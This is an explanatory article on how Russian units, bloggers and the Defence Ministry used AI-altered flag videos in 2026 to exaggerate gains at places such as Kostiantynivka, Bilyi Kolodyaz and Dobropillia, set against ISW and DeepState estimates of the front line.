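# AI-faked videos of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine, 2026

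## What did the Financial Times report in November 2026?

During 2026, Russian military units and pro-war bloggers published videos of soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian towns and villages that Russia had not taken. Analysts believe dozens of these clips are AI-generated or AI-altered. The Financial Times brought the practice to wide notice on 9 November 2026. It reported that units and bloggers were using such footage to exaggerate Russia's gains, that the Russian Defence Ministry and state media had shared some of the clips, and that commanders under pressure to produce victories might be misleading their superiors.

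The article is open only to subscribers, so this section relies on other outlets' summaries, chiefly two published the same day. The New Voice of Ukraine, a Kyiv news site, published the fuller one, *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). The Daily Beast, an American site, published a shorter and more mocking one, McHardy's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* (2026). McHardy's quotations are probably closer to the Financial Times's original wording, since those in the Ukrainian site's summary read like translations.

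### ISW's count and the newspaper's own reporting

Most summaries repeated a figure of 35 videos, which the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front every day, had published two months earlier. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), dated 10 September, reports at least 35 clips from June, July and August that analysts suspected of AI alteration. Commercial detection software also found AI alteration in at least ten of them, with high confidence. The New Voice of Ukraine dropped some of this caution and wrote of 35 "deepfake videos", the press's usual term for AI-made or AI-altered footage. *Ruske snage koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za lažno prikazivanje uspjeha na frontu* (2026), a summary by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, kept the word "suspicious" and gave the September date.

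ISW had also made two of the newspaper's other main points. Its analysts had found suspected fakes on the channels of the Defence Ministry and the state news agency TASS. They had also suggested that some units might be using altered footage to persuade military leaders that they had met Kremlin deadlines. ISW raised a simpler possibility as well, that the units wanted to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public.

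The Financial Times's own reporting begins with a clip from after the period that ISW studied. In October, Russian commanders told President Vladimir Putin that they had captured Dobropillia, a town in Ukraine's Donetsk region, and the Defence Ministry released drone footage of soldiers waving flags in the ruins. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), a group that investigates the war from public sources, told the newspaper that a flag in the footage changes position in a way that no compression or sensor fault could explain. "No doubt this segment has been manipulated," McHardy quotes him as saying. This is one expert's reading of one segment, but it adds to the September analysis because it comes from outside ISW and concerns footage that the ministry itself released to support a claim made to the president.

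Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's maps and imagery team, told the newspaper that the videos belong to a wider campaign of "cognitive warfare". ISW uses the term for attempts to steer an opponent's decisions by shaping what the opponent believes, in this case that Ukraine's defences are collapsing and that Russia is bound to win. Mealie also thought that individual units and the bloggers close to them were making the clips on their own initiative. His remarks explain ISW's findings but don't independently confirm them. Dara Massicot, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, spoke about Russian claims in general. Massicot thought that the gap between those claims and reality was widening and that the Kremlin faced no pressure at home to correct the record.

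The newspaper relied on anonymous sources for its most serious claim, that false reports distort Russian command. McHardy attributes the main quotation to one person familiar with Putin's thinking, who described a boast about a captured settlement passing from colonel to general, then to the General Staff and finally to the president. "By the time they're done reporting they've already retreated," the person said. New orders are then issued as if Russian troops still held the settlement.

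Those quoted words are not about AI. The troops in the story did reach the settlement, but the report remained in place after they were no longer there. Yet the Ukrainian news agency UNN headlined its summary, *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026), with the statement that Russian generals had begun showing Putin fake victories edited with AI. The text below the headline adds "probably". The quotations in these summaries support the view that inflated reports reach the top leadership, but they do not establish that anyone showed Putin an AI-altered video.

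According to UNN, the newspaper also compared Putin's totals with outside estimates. In September Putin said that Russian forces had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year. Analysts using public sources estimated that Russian-held territory had grown by at most 1,500 square kilometres, and ISW estimated a net gain of 119 from January to October. ISW's figure isn't quite comparable with Putin's because it subtracts land that Ukraine retook and covers about a month more. Putin's total was more than four times the analysts' upper estimate.

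The practice continued despite the publicity. On 15 November, six days after the article, a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka, a city in Donetsk Oblast. Katola (2026) reported in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that ISW judged the clip to have been doctored with AI. The clip credited the strike to the 3rd Army Corps, which had already featured in suspected videos over the summer.

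### The front in autumn 2026

The front runs from the Belarusian border to the mouth of the Dnipro river on the Black Sea. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, by the analyst Ivan Torres, writing as Jomini of the West (2026), divides it into three parts: the northern border from Chernihiv to Kharkiv, the Donbas in the east, and the south from Velyka Novosilka to Kherson. Russia's main effort is in the Donbas, the industrial area made up of Donetsk and Luhansk oblasts.

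To capture all of the Donbas, Russia still needs mainly the Fortress Belt, a chain of heavily defended cities in Donetsk Oblast that runs from Sloviansk and Kramatorsk south through Druzhkivka to Kostiantynivka. Euromaidan Press reported in *ISW: Russia's grand territorial ambitions are divorced from battlefield reality* that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had restated the demand that Ukraine withdraw from four oblasts, including Donetsk. Ukraine would then have to hand over cities that Russian troops have not managed to take, which gives Moscow a reason to make their fall look close.

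Dobropillia lies southwest of the belt, and one of its two main roads leads to Kramatorsk. ISW did not think that taking the town would open the way to an encirclement. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports the institute's judgment that Russian forces could try to push north from Dobropillia and cut the supply routes to Kramatorsk, but could not move fast enough to succeed. Near Lyman, on the other side of the belt, a Ukrainian offensive called Operation Vivaldi had already thwarted the attempt to envelop the belt.

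The Russian army did much worse in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. The Moscow Times' *Russia Makes Steady Gains in Ukraine in October* (2025) reported an analysis of ISW data by the news agency AFP, which found that Russia had taken 461 square kilometres in October 2025, about its monthly average for that year. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), issued by a project that works with ISW, gives ISW's figure for October 2026, a net Russian loss of 27.29 square kilometres and the second monthly loss in a row. Russian forces gained ground in Sumy and Zaporizhzhia oblasts but lost it everywhere else, including Donetsk Oblast. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian killed and seriously wounded that month at 54,400, the highest monthly number of the war, though an army at war has reasons to overstate the enemy's losses. By any of these measures, a Russian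 commander expected to capture a town in October was badly placed to do so.

Dobropillia was a partial exception. ISW recorded marginal Russian advances in the town during October and thought that Russian forces kept the initiative immediately around it. The claim that Russia had captured the town therefore greatly exaggerated real but small gains. According to Jomini of the West, which relies on Ukrainian military data to map the front line, the nearest ground that Russia firmly held by 30 November was 1.7 kilometres southeast of the town centre.

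### The analysts and the bloggers

Most of what outsiders know about the videos comes from people with a side in the war, and it helps to know which.

ISW favours Western support for Ukraine and treats Russian claims as those of an adversary. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*, the page that introduces its daily bulletins, its analysts use only public information, including commercial satellite images, and list their sources in endnotes so that others can check them. They do not map the positions of Ukrainian units or forecast Ukrainian actions, and they collect nothing on Ukrainian activities beyond public statements and reporting. ISW will therefore know far more about false Russian claims than about any false Ukrainian ones.

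ISW (2025) has apologised for at least one lapse in its maps, an unauthorised edit to its interactive map of Ukraine on the night of 15 November 2025. Staff removed the edit before the next day's work began, and ISW stated that no assessment had used it. Other groups also map the front line, and the Kyiv Independent points out that most of the maps available online come from volunteer collectives such as the Finland-based Black Bird Group.

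A better test of ISW's bias is to compare its numbers with those of mappers on the Russian side. Putin claimed 1,301 square kilometres for September 2026. Slivochny Kapriz, a Russian project that keeps its own map, estimated that Russian-held territory had grown by 177.1, and ISW found that Russian forces had captured 175.54. These two figures for Russian gains differ by less than two square kilometres, though their sources have opposite sympathies, and Putin's number is about seven times as large as either. UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War* reports all three. The outlet is openly pro-Ukrainian, but it had no motive to invent an agreement between ISW and a Russian mapper. ISW differs from Slivochny Kapriz on Ukrainian gains, since it also counted 256.35 square kilometres that Russia had lost.

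CIT is a Russian group led by Leviev, who opposes the war and works in exile. Like ISW, it uses public material, mainly photographs, videos and posts on social media. Its members dislike the Russian command, so Leviev's verdict on the Dobropillia clip rests on the visible fault in the footage rather than on neutrality.

The milbloggers, or military bloggers, are on the other side. They publish mostly on the messaging app Telegram and often have contacts in particular units. They support the invasion but are not loyal to the generals. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 26, 2025* (2025) says they heavily criticised Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, for exaggerated territorial claims in August 2025. When Gerasimov made more such claims that October, one milblogger concluded that they were meant to convince US President Donald Trump that Ukraine was in serious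 trouble at the front.

Milbloggers are split in the same way over the videos. Some post the suspected clips. One who uses the name Divgen published footage in July of an oddly oversized soldier with a flag at Bilyi Kolodyaz, a village in Kharkiv Oblast. Others ridicule the practice as "neural flag-sticking", after the neural networks that generate the images. Their ridicule is useful evidence because a milblogger who calls a Russian clip fake embarrasses the army he or she wants to win, and so has less reason than a Ukrainian officer to invent the charge.

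### AI-altered footage, infiltration and control

A flag video shows soldiers displaying a flag in a settlement, which their side offers as proof that it has taken the place. In an AI-generated flag video, a generative model (software that produces images from a written description or sample pictures) has made all of the footage. In an AI-altered one, the footage is real but the model has added something, such as a soldier with a flag. ISW found that Russian sources had altered genuine views of the settlements in question and spliced the altered scenes together with authentic ones. Viewers who recognise the streets and rooftops in such a video can therefore confirm where it was filmed, but not who was there.

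Most of the 35 clips are suspected videos, meaning that analysts think someone used AI on them. Software-flagged videos are the smaller group that detection software also identified as AI-altered with high confidence. Neither label means that someone has confessed to altering a video or that anyone has found the unaltered original.

Military analysts also distinguish infiltration, in which a few soldiers enter an area their side does not hold, from control, in which a side holds an area well enough to keep the enemy from operating there. In an August briefing on how it maps the front, ISW (2026) argued that the Russian military was using infiltration to feign a rapid advance while barely advancing. ISW's maps now show infiltrated areas as a separate layer. Including those areas increases Russia's net loss for October 2026 from 27.29 to 76.38 square kilometres.

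Real infiltration is still the more common method. Sources in the Ukrainian military command told BBC News Ukraine in September that Russian units turn to AI when they cannot get even a small assault group into a settlement, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). Infiltrating a city can also fall far short of controlling it. Russian soldiers first slipped into Kostiantynivka, at the southern end of the Fortress Belt, in October 2025, but according to ISW they had made no significant tactical gains six months later.

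## How did flag videos become proof of captured territory, and when did AI enter?

On 30 August 2025, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, claimed that Russian forces had taken about half of Kupiansk, a city in Kharkiv Oblast that Ukraine had liberated in 2022. Even pro-Russian Telegram channels disputed the claim, and within days Russia's Defence Ministry published videos to support it.

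The ministry's drone footage, posted on 3 September, shows lone soldiers walking through Kupiansk with a Russian flag. Analysts geolocated the scenes by matching streets and buildings to maps and satellite images, and placed the soldiers at four points in the north, north-west and centre of the city. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 3, 2025* (2025), one soldier unfurled the flag for a few seconds and then started to run from the street. Ukrainian officers reported that the soldiers had worn civilian clothes to get into the city and that Ukrainian forces had since killed them.

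Analysts at the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), in their *Sitrep for Sept. 1-5, 2025* (2025), also thought it highly likely that Ukrainian drones had struck all or nearly all of the men, since the Ukrainian side had published footage of the strikes and its troops had retrieved the flag. They were less sure whether the men wore civilian clothes, because most of the footage was too poor to tell dark civilian clothes from camouflage, though one clip clearly shows people in light civilian dress. They also thought it significant that Russian soldiers could now reach the centre of Kupiansk at all. The ministry's videos showed real infiltration but falsely presented it as control.

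The tactic takes only one to three soldiers, who slip between Ukrainian positions, which are often far apart, and hold up a flag while a Russian drone films them from above. The clip ends before showing whether they stay, leave or die. It then circulates as proof that the settlement has fallen.

ISW dates Russian attempts to exploit mapping in this way to at least September 2025, but the practice is probably a few months older. ISW's September 2026 study cites a Ukrainian army news item from June 2025, with a headline about Russian assault troops in the Zaporizhzhia region going to their deaths to unfurl a flag for a drone. Before that, Russian forces had used drones to hang flags in settlements without sending anyone in, but footage of a living soldier with a flag was more convincing.

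### How a flag could move the line on a map

People who map the war from public sources rely heavily on geolocated footage because they cannot visit most of the front. Footage of a Russian soldier at a known street corner is good evidence that Russian troops got at least that far. Many maps also mark the "forward line of own troops", an American military term for the most forward positions where observers have seen a side's forces in any kind of operation. By that definition, two men on a raid can move the line several kilometres, even if they are killed the same day.

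ISW acknowledged that its map's layer of assessed Russian advances did not separate lasting positions from brief raids. Russia had already benefited from this confusion when small groups broke through near Dobropillia in August 2025. On 3 September ISW announced a new feature that marks infiltrations as points, without counting the ground as captured. It argued that the Kremlin appeared to be exploiting mapping methods, including ISW's. That is an inference about intent, and ISW had some interest in making it, but the map had this weakness whether or not the Kremlin planned to exploit it.

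The Kupiansk videos did not persuade many of the milbloggers. One accused the command of the 6th Combined Arms Army of lying to its superiors about its success in the city. The blogger also pointed out that older ministry footage of captured towns showed several soldiers close up for minutes at a time, while these clips showed single men briefly and from a distance. Another, who has ties to the Kremlin, found it curious that the streets showed almost no destruction. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the blogger Anatoly Radov, citing Russian soldiers, described much of the area around Kupiansk as a "grey zone" where small groups moved through the forests.

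Some flag videos did not require a raid. Near Lyman, in late September 2025, Russian commanders reportedly had soldiers put up flags at positions they already held, for staged videos aimed at viewers in Russia. The units were otherwise avoiding combat and waiting in dugouts for reinforcements, according to Ukrainian News' *Russians raise flags to pretend to be superior to Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2025), which summarises an ISW bulletin.

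### Longer videos and a slower advance

Russian sources had mostly posted short single clips, but during the winter of 2025 they began to release more polished montages of flag scenes from many places. A montage makes a few separate raids look like an advance along a broad front.

The real advance was slowing at the time. DeepState, a Ukrainian group of analysts that maps the front, put Russian gains at 259 square kilometres in September 2025 and 267 in October, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians launched record assaults in November* (2025). Russia gained much more in November, roughly 505 square kilometres. That figure is calculated from Romanenko's *Russia occupied 445 sq km of Ukrainian territory in December* (2025), which gives DeepState's December total of 445 square kilometres and its estimate that this was 12 per cent below November's. DeepState linked a fall in assaults in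 December to Russia's growing shortage of men.

Russia's monthly territorial gain fell to 126 square kilometres in February 2026, half of January's and the lowest since July 2024, according to *Russian troops occupied 126 sq. km of Ukrainian territory in February* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. In April it was 141 square kilometres.

These numbers are imprecise. ISW estimated that Russia gained 461 square kilometres in October 2025, while DeepState estimated 267. For April 2026, Kyiv Post reported that DeepState had recorded a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres, while ISW estimated that Russia had lost control of 116, its first monthly loss since 2024. Comparing months within one group's figures is therefore safer than comparing the two groups. Both found that Russia was advancing much more slowly in spring 2026 than in the previous autumn.

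### The first AI flag footage

AI fakes had appeared earlier in the war. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. In late 2025, during the fighting for Pokrovsk and Kupiansk, clips spread showing invented Ukrainian soldiers despairing or surrendering. In April 2026 Sensity AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI fakes, described more than 1,000 AI videos from the war. The surrender videos were meant to weaken Ukrainian morale, whether or not viewers believed that Russia had taken a particular street. Flag videos are meant to show that Russia has captured a specific place, and their audience includes mapmakers, foreign governments and possibly the Russian army's own senior officers.

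Russian sources presented a clip from early May 2026 as showing troops of Ukraine's 81st Air Assault Brigade surrendering and raising a Russian flag in Piskunivka, a village in Donetsk Oblast. According to Kyiv Post, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, judged that the footage was AI-generated. In August, Gerasimov claimed that Russian forces had taken Piskunivka, and detection software rated several flag scenes from the village as AI-altered with high confidence.

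ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 10, 2026* (2026) reported a growing amount of AI-created footage "in recent days" showing Russian soldiers raising flags in several sectors of the front. Russian sources had released much of it just before Victory Day on 9 May, Russia's main patriotic holiday. ISW suggested that the clips might be meant to compensate for Russian forces' failure to make the advances expected by the holiday. It also took the quality of the videos as a sign of a coordinated Kremlin campaign, but by September it instead described the making of AI footage as a grassroots effort by some bloggers and units.

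In its September study, ISW states that it first observed AI-altered flag videos on 11 June 2026, although its own bulletin had described AI flag footage a month earlier. The study cites the May bulletin in its notes, but only on exaggerated claims and real flag raids, and does not explain the later date.

The study may give 11 June because it counted only videos from 1 June onwards, and the first clip in its sample dates from 11 June. The dates may also differ because of wording. In May ISW wrote of footage "created" with AI, which could mean wholly AI-generated videos such as an invented surrender, while the June date refers to AI-altered ones. This explanation is weaker because the study does not keep the two terms strictly apart. ISW may also have looked again at the May clips and become less sure of them, though the Ukrainian finding on Piskunivka did not depend on ISW. The earliest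 reported AI flag footage appeared in early May, and such footage became regular in June. ISW counted at least eight suspected videos in June, 13 in July and 14 in August.

Likely AI-generated footage published on 14 June showed men of the 1st Guards Tank Army raising flags or walking about in six settlements near Kupiansk and Borova, a town farther south. Filming real soldiers in these places would have required successfully infiltrating all six. Military bloggers then cited the footage as evidence of an advance.

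### Kostiantynivka, June and July 2026

Kostiantynivka was the main target of Russia's spring and summer offensive. Russian forces missed a May deadline for taking it despite a large effort to replenish units in the area, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia gains ground in Kostiantynivka but Fortress Belt stays out of reach* (2026).

The city was in real danger in June. In its *Sitrep for June 15-19, 2026* (2026), the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT) reported videos of Russian assault troops in the centre and just north of it, and said the situation for Ukraine continued to worsen. DeepState's analysts compared the city with Pokrovsk, where Russian groups had infiltrated for months, cut the supply routes and then taken one neighbourhood after another. But CIT thought flag videos published at about the same time from Rai-Oleksandrivka, a village south-east of Sloviansk, showed continued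 infiltration rather than control.

On 15 June, new footage appeared showing soldiers with Russian flags on Kostiantynivka's western outskirts, in the south-west of the city and in the nearby village of Dovha Balka. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed the capture of Dovha Balka the same day. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) said there was reason to believe the videos might be AI-generated.

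Also on 15 June, Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin, who commanded Ukraine's 19th Army Corps in the area, said that Russian commanders had already reported the capture of Kostiantynivka to their superiors and were now attacking to make the report true. According to RBC-Ukraine, he also said that they were looking for evidence on the ground. Bakulin was defending the city and had good reason to make the Russian command look foolish, and he did not say how he knew what it had reported. Another Ukrainian officer, Colonel Vladyslav Voloshyn, made the same charge that day about villages north-west of Huliaipole, in the south. He said that Russian command maps already marked them as captured.

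Bakulin thought some of the flag footage was real. He mentioned a high-quality video of soldiers holding flags, published by Russia's 4th Separate Motorized Rifle Brigade, and said Ukrainian forces had struck those soldiers soon afterwards. If he was right, real flag raids and suspected AI videos appeared in the same battle within days of each other. He estimated that 93 to 153 Russian soldiers were inside the city. Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by the news site Hromadske put the number in the centre at 100 to 250.

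By the end of June, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026), Russian forces had some presence in 36.98 per cent of Kostiantynivka, including areas they had infiltrated but did not control. About three-quarters of the ground they gained or infiltrated that month was there.

On the evening of 3 July Putin met Gerasimov and several other commanders and announced that Kostiantynivka had fallen. Major General Anton Grunis of the 4th Brigade and Colonel Alexander Kartakavin of the 6th Motorized Rifle Division described how their battalions had taken particular factories, churches and neighbourhoods. The ministry released at least ten videos that day showing soldiers with flags in what it said were parts of the city. The next day Putin cited the capture in a call with Trump.

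The flag footage was the most visible evidence for the claim that Russia had captured Kostiantynivka, but much of the other evidence contradicted it. When Russian troops hold an area, Ukrainian drone operators usually strike them there and publish the video. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 4, 2026* (2026), such videos did not cover the whole city. ISW also had not seen signs of Russian vehicles, mortars or artillery operating inside the city, which it would expect if Russia controlled it. Ukrainian military sources had said that their soldiers still outnumbered the Russians there on 23 June. Even some Russian commanders and milbloggers were still saying on 3 and 4 July that Ukrainian troops held positions in the city, and their statements are harder to dismiss than a Ukrainian denial.

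DeepState's map for 3 July also showed significant parts of the city outside Russian control, as Paton Walsh, Butenko and Tarasova-Markina (2026) reported for CNN in *Putin's false claim of the capture of one Ukrainian town*. Zelensky responded to the announcement by inviting Putin to hold peace talks in Kostiantynivka if Russia really held it. A week later, Bakulin's corps published a video of its drones attacking Russian soldiers in the ruins and commented that the enemy "paints victories on screens".

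It is less clear how much of the July footage was AI-altered. On 4 July ISW could not tell for much of it, and suggested that Russian sources were releasing so many clips at once partly to make checking harder. In September ISW counted at least four suspected or assessed AI-altered videos from Kostiantynivka on 3 and 4 July. Detection software had rated one of them, posted by the state news agency TASS, as altered, with high confidence. The true number may be three, because one of the four links ISW lists is a Defence Ministry post with a lower serial number than a ministry post ISW dates to June, so it was probably published before July. Several of the ministry's ten clips may well show real soldiers who reached the places shown.

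Another claim from 3 July is harder to explain by infiltration. The ministry announced the capture of Oleksandrivka, a settlement farther west, and released flag footage. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 3, 2026* (2026), the nearest area that Russian soldiers had even infiltrated was 15 kilometres away. ISW did not determine at the time whether the footage was AI-altered.

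### The claims beside the measured gains

At the 3 July meeting, Putin and Gerasimov also gave totals for the year and for June. ISW's figures for both periods include areas and settlements that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated, which makes Russia's gains look larger. The August figures cover only Donetsk Oblast and come from ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 2, 2026* (2026).

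| Period and area | Russian claim | ISW's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to early July 2026, whole front | over 3,000 sq km, 133 settlements (Putin) | 621.7 sq km, 64 settlements |
| June 2026, whole front | 636 sq km, 29 settlements (Gerasimov) | 30.42 sq km, 20 settlements |
| August 2026, Donetsk Oblast | 270 sq km, 15 settlements (Putin) | 73.14 sq km seized, 104.44 with infiltrated areas |

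Gerasimov claimed about 21 times as much area for June as ISW did, but less than one and a half times as many settlements. This is partly because ISW counted a settlement if Russian soldiers had entered any part of it. A few soldiers with a flag can add a village to a list while adding very little to the area their army holds. Putin's claimed total for the year then more than doubled in under three months, reaching 6,500 square kilometres in September.

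ISW's figures also show the slowdown. ISW recorded 481.25 square kilometres of Russian gains in June 2025, about 16 times as much as in June 2026, even though the 2026 figure includes infiltrated ground.

In August, Russian sources began using suspected AI footage to deny losses as well. On 12 August, Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had finished a counteroffensive around Oleksandrivka and liberated 26 settlements. ISW estimated that Ukraine had retaken about 627 square kilometres there and in the neighbouring sector since late January, slightly more than Russia had gained or infiltrated along the whole front in the first half of the year. On 14 August, the milblogger channel Voin DV posted a video that appeared to show Russian soldiers still holding several of the liberated villages. Detection software rated the scenes from six of the villages as AI-altered with high confidence.

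## What happened at Bilyi Kolodyaz and Dobropillia?

Bilyi Kolodyaz is a village in Kharkiv Oblast, south-east of Vovchansk and close to the Russian border. A blogger claimed the village for Russia in late July 2026, and the Russian Defence Ministry then did the same. In October, the chief of the General Staff claimed Dobropillia, and the ministry itself released the footage.

### Bilyi Kolodyaz, July and August 2026

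On 27 July the milblogger Divgen posted footage of a soldier raising a Russian flag on the eastern outskirts of Bilyi Kolodyaz. Divgen credited the capture to the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment, part of Russia's 14th Army Corps.

The soldier is far too tall for the surroundings and then suddenly disappears. An unusual camera angle can make a person look somewhat too big, but the disappearance is harder to explain, because a real soldier would have to walk out of view or step behind something unless someone cut the footage. ISW treats the clip as a suspected fake and mentions no result from detection software, so the case against it rests on what viewers could see.

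The next day ArmyInform, the Ukrainian army's news agency, ran a headline about a six-metre occupier that Russia had generated with AI. ArmyInform is not a neutral source, but Russian pro-war channels also called the clip AI-altered. ISW's notes link to posts by Rybar, one of the largest of these channels, and by Anatoly Radov, the blogger who had described the "grey zone" around Kupiansk a year earlier. Radov suggested that the original video came from a private chat used by the unit's commander and that someone altered it afterwards. ISW repeats this suggestion without confirming it. If Radov is right, the regiment had real footage of the village before anyone added the giant.

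Russian sources had already credited the regiment with a doubtful capture. In April, according to Ukraine's 16th Army Corps, the regiment failed in a motorised assault towards the village of Vovchanski Khutory. On 29 May Russian sources announced that it had taken another village, Karaichne. At the end of August, ISW still did not think that Russian forces controlled Karaichne.

On 30 July, a source that reports on Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces, which fights along this part of the border, claimed that the grouping's commander, Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed two officers over the footage. Even so, the ministry later announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodyaz, about a week after the clip appeared, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the Financial Times article. Ukraine's General Staff reported that Russian troops were still 10 kilometres outside the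 village.

If the dismissals took place, the ministry claimed a village after one of its own generals had punished officers for faking its capture. The report of the dismissals comes from a single source and may be wrong. Perhaps the regiment's report of success had gone up the chain of command separately from the video, and nobody withdrew it when the video was ridiculed. Or Nikiforov may have objected more to the embarrassment than to the false claim.

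Nikiforov's later statements make that last explanation more plausible. In October he said that Russian forces had taken more than 300 square kilometres of Sumy Oblast during the summer and autumn. ISW's estimate for the whole year up to then was 99.1 square kilometres, according to *Перебільшили успіхи Росії на фронті у 65 разів* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Since Nikiforov made such claims himself, he probably did not dismiss the two officers out of concern for accuracy.

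The 10-kilometre distance comes from the Ukrainian army, and it doesn't strictly rule out a visit by two or three infiltrators. But the ministry had claimed the whole village. ISW counted five captured settlements and 114.66 square kilometres in all of Kharkiv Oblast from January to mid-October. Gerasimov credited the Northern Grouping with 28 settlements and 461 square kilometres.

### The announcement of 16 October

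Gerasimov gave those figures on 16 October, when Putin visited a command post and met him and several other commanders. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Герасимов доложил об установлении контроля над Добропольем в ДНР* (2026), Gerasimov also said that the "Centre" grouping, which fights in western Donetsk Oblast, had taken control of Dobropillia.

Putin announced the capture too. According to *Putin, Donetsk için önemli Dobropolye şehrini aldıklarını bildirdi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, he said it opened a direct route to the borders of the "Donetsk People's Republic", Russia's name for the oblast. He also gave his total of 6,500 square kilometres for the year at this meeting, though the Ukrainian agency UNN had dated that figure to September, probably by mistake.

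In early September Pavlo Palisa, a deputy head of Zelensky's office, said that Russia's political leaders had ordered the capture of all of Donetsk Oblast by the end of 2026, while the Russian military spoke of 31 March 2027. ForUA's *Добропілля залишається під контролем ЗСУ* (2026) also cites a Reuters report in which a source close to the Kremlin said that commanders had promised Putin they would meet the earlier date. ISW calculated that at their current pace Russian forces would not reach the oblast's borders before October 2032.

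Dobropillia was one of many claims that day. The table compares some of the others with ISW's estimates, as 24 Kanal reported them.

| Subject | Russian claim, 16 October | ISW's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole front since 1 September | over 1,800 sq km, 92 settlements (Gerasimov) | net Russian loss of 122 sq km |
| Donetsk Oblast since September | about 500 sq km, 23 settlements (Gerasimov) | net Russian loss of 198.28 sq km, three settlements taken |
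| Donetsk Oblast still under Ukrainian control | 2,748 sq km (Putin) | 5,530 sq km |
| Druzhkivka | Russian troops inside the city (Gerasimov) | at least 12 km away |
| Kramatorsk | Russian troops on the outskirts (Gerasimov) | at least 9 km away |
| Zaporizhzhia Oblast since September | over 180 sq km, 10 settlements, in the east (Gerasimov) | 104.5 sq km, eight settlements, in the whole oblast |

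Gerasimov claimed less than twice the area that ISW did in Zaporizhzhia Oblast, where Russian forces were advancing. In Donetsk Oblast, the Kremlin's priority, he claimed a large gain for a period when Russian forces lost more ground than they gained.

The claim about Dobropillia was one of the less far-fetched ones in Donetsk, because Russian troops were close to the town. But ISW found no evidence that they had advanced into it, apart from limited attempts at infiltration.

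### The flag in the window

In the ministry's drone footage, a soldier waves a Russian flag from the window of a badly damaged building. Doubts about it appeared within three days. On 19 October, ForUA reported that the clip was probably AI-made because the soldier moved unnaturally. It also quoted a Russian pro-war channel, which sarcastically asked whether the Centre grouping had now learned AI flag-sticking from its colleagues in the "West" grouping. The question wasn't an analysis of the clip, but it came from the Russian side three weeks before the Financial Times article.

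Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team later gave the newspaper a more specific reason. In The New Voice of Ukraine's translation of his remarks, he says the flag suddenly shifts and looks as though someone had attached it to the pole by its opposite edge. A flag can flap, twist or wrap around its pole, but the same edge stays attached.

Leviev ruled out compression artefacts and sensor errors, the two usual innocent explanations for strange details in drone footage. Compression errors can break the picture into blocks, smear it, or leave part of an earlier frame in place. A faulty sensor adds noise or dead spots, and a slow one can bend fast-moving objects. None of these faults would normally produce an intact flag hanging from the wrong edge. A video model can easily produce one, because it generates a plausible picture of a flag and may not keep the same edge fastened throughout.

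A hidden cut could also make the flag seem to switch edges, if the soldier turned it round between two takes and an editor joined them. But the soldier and the drone's view would probably jump at the same moment, and Leviev described only the flag as moving. In published translations, he calls the segment "manipulated" or "fabricated", and neither word refers to AI. His observation is therefore strong evidence that someone tampered with the footage, but somewhat weaker evidence of how they did it.

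Nobody has publicly traced the footage to its source, according to the Ukrainian news aggregator h.ua's digest of the coverage. The clip does not show whether the ministry altered the footage itself or published footage that a unit had altered before sending it in.

### Who held Dobropillia?

Ukrainian officials denied that Russia had captured Dobropillia. On 17 October Andriy Kovalov, the General Staff's spokesperson, called Gerasimov's claims lies and manipulation, according to *Ukraine's General Staff rejects Gerasimov's claims of capturing Dobropillia* (2026), another report by The New Voice of Ukraine. Zelensky said the next day that Ukraine controlled the town, and Kyrylo Budanov, the head of his office, said the same on 20 October. According to one headline that day, Budanov also accused the Centre grouping's commander of misinforming Putin.

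These men would probably have denied the capture even if it had happened, at least at first. DeepState's map is better evidence because it also records Ukrainian setbacks. On 19 October it showed Dobropillia under Ukrainian control. The same day, DeepState's analysts reported that a Russian advance near Novyi Donbas had enlarged the grey zone (ground that neither side firmly holds) east of the town.

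Ukrainian soldiers also described real flag raids in the area, much like those at Kupiansk a year earlier. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles brigade, told 24 Kanal on 20 October that Ukrainian forces killed or captured the raiders within about a minute. Ukraine's National Guard reported that pairs of Russian soldiers were trying to reach the edges of nearby villages, and said it firmly held three of those villages, Zolotyi Kolodiaz, Petrivka and Novotroitske.

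Fedorenko insisted that the town was securely held, and his brigade had an interest in saying so. But his account leaves open the possibility that some Russian soldiers stood in Dobropillia with a flag for a few seconds, and the fault Leviev found in the video does not rule this out. The raids and the suspected video supported the same claim, as they had in Kostiantynivka in the summer.

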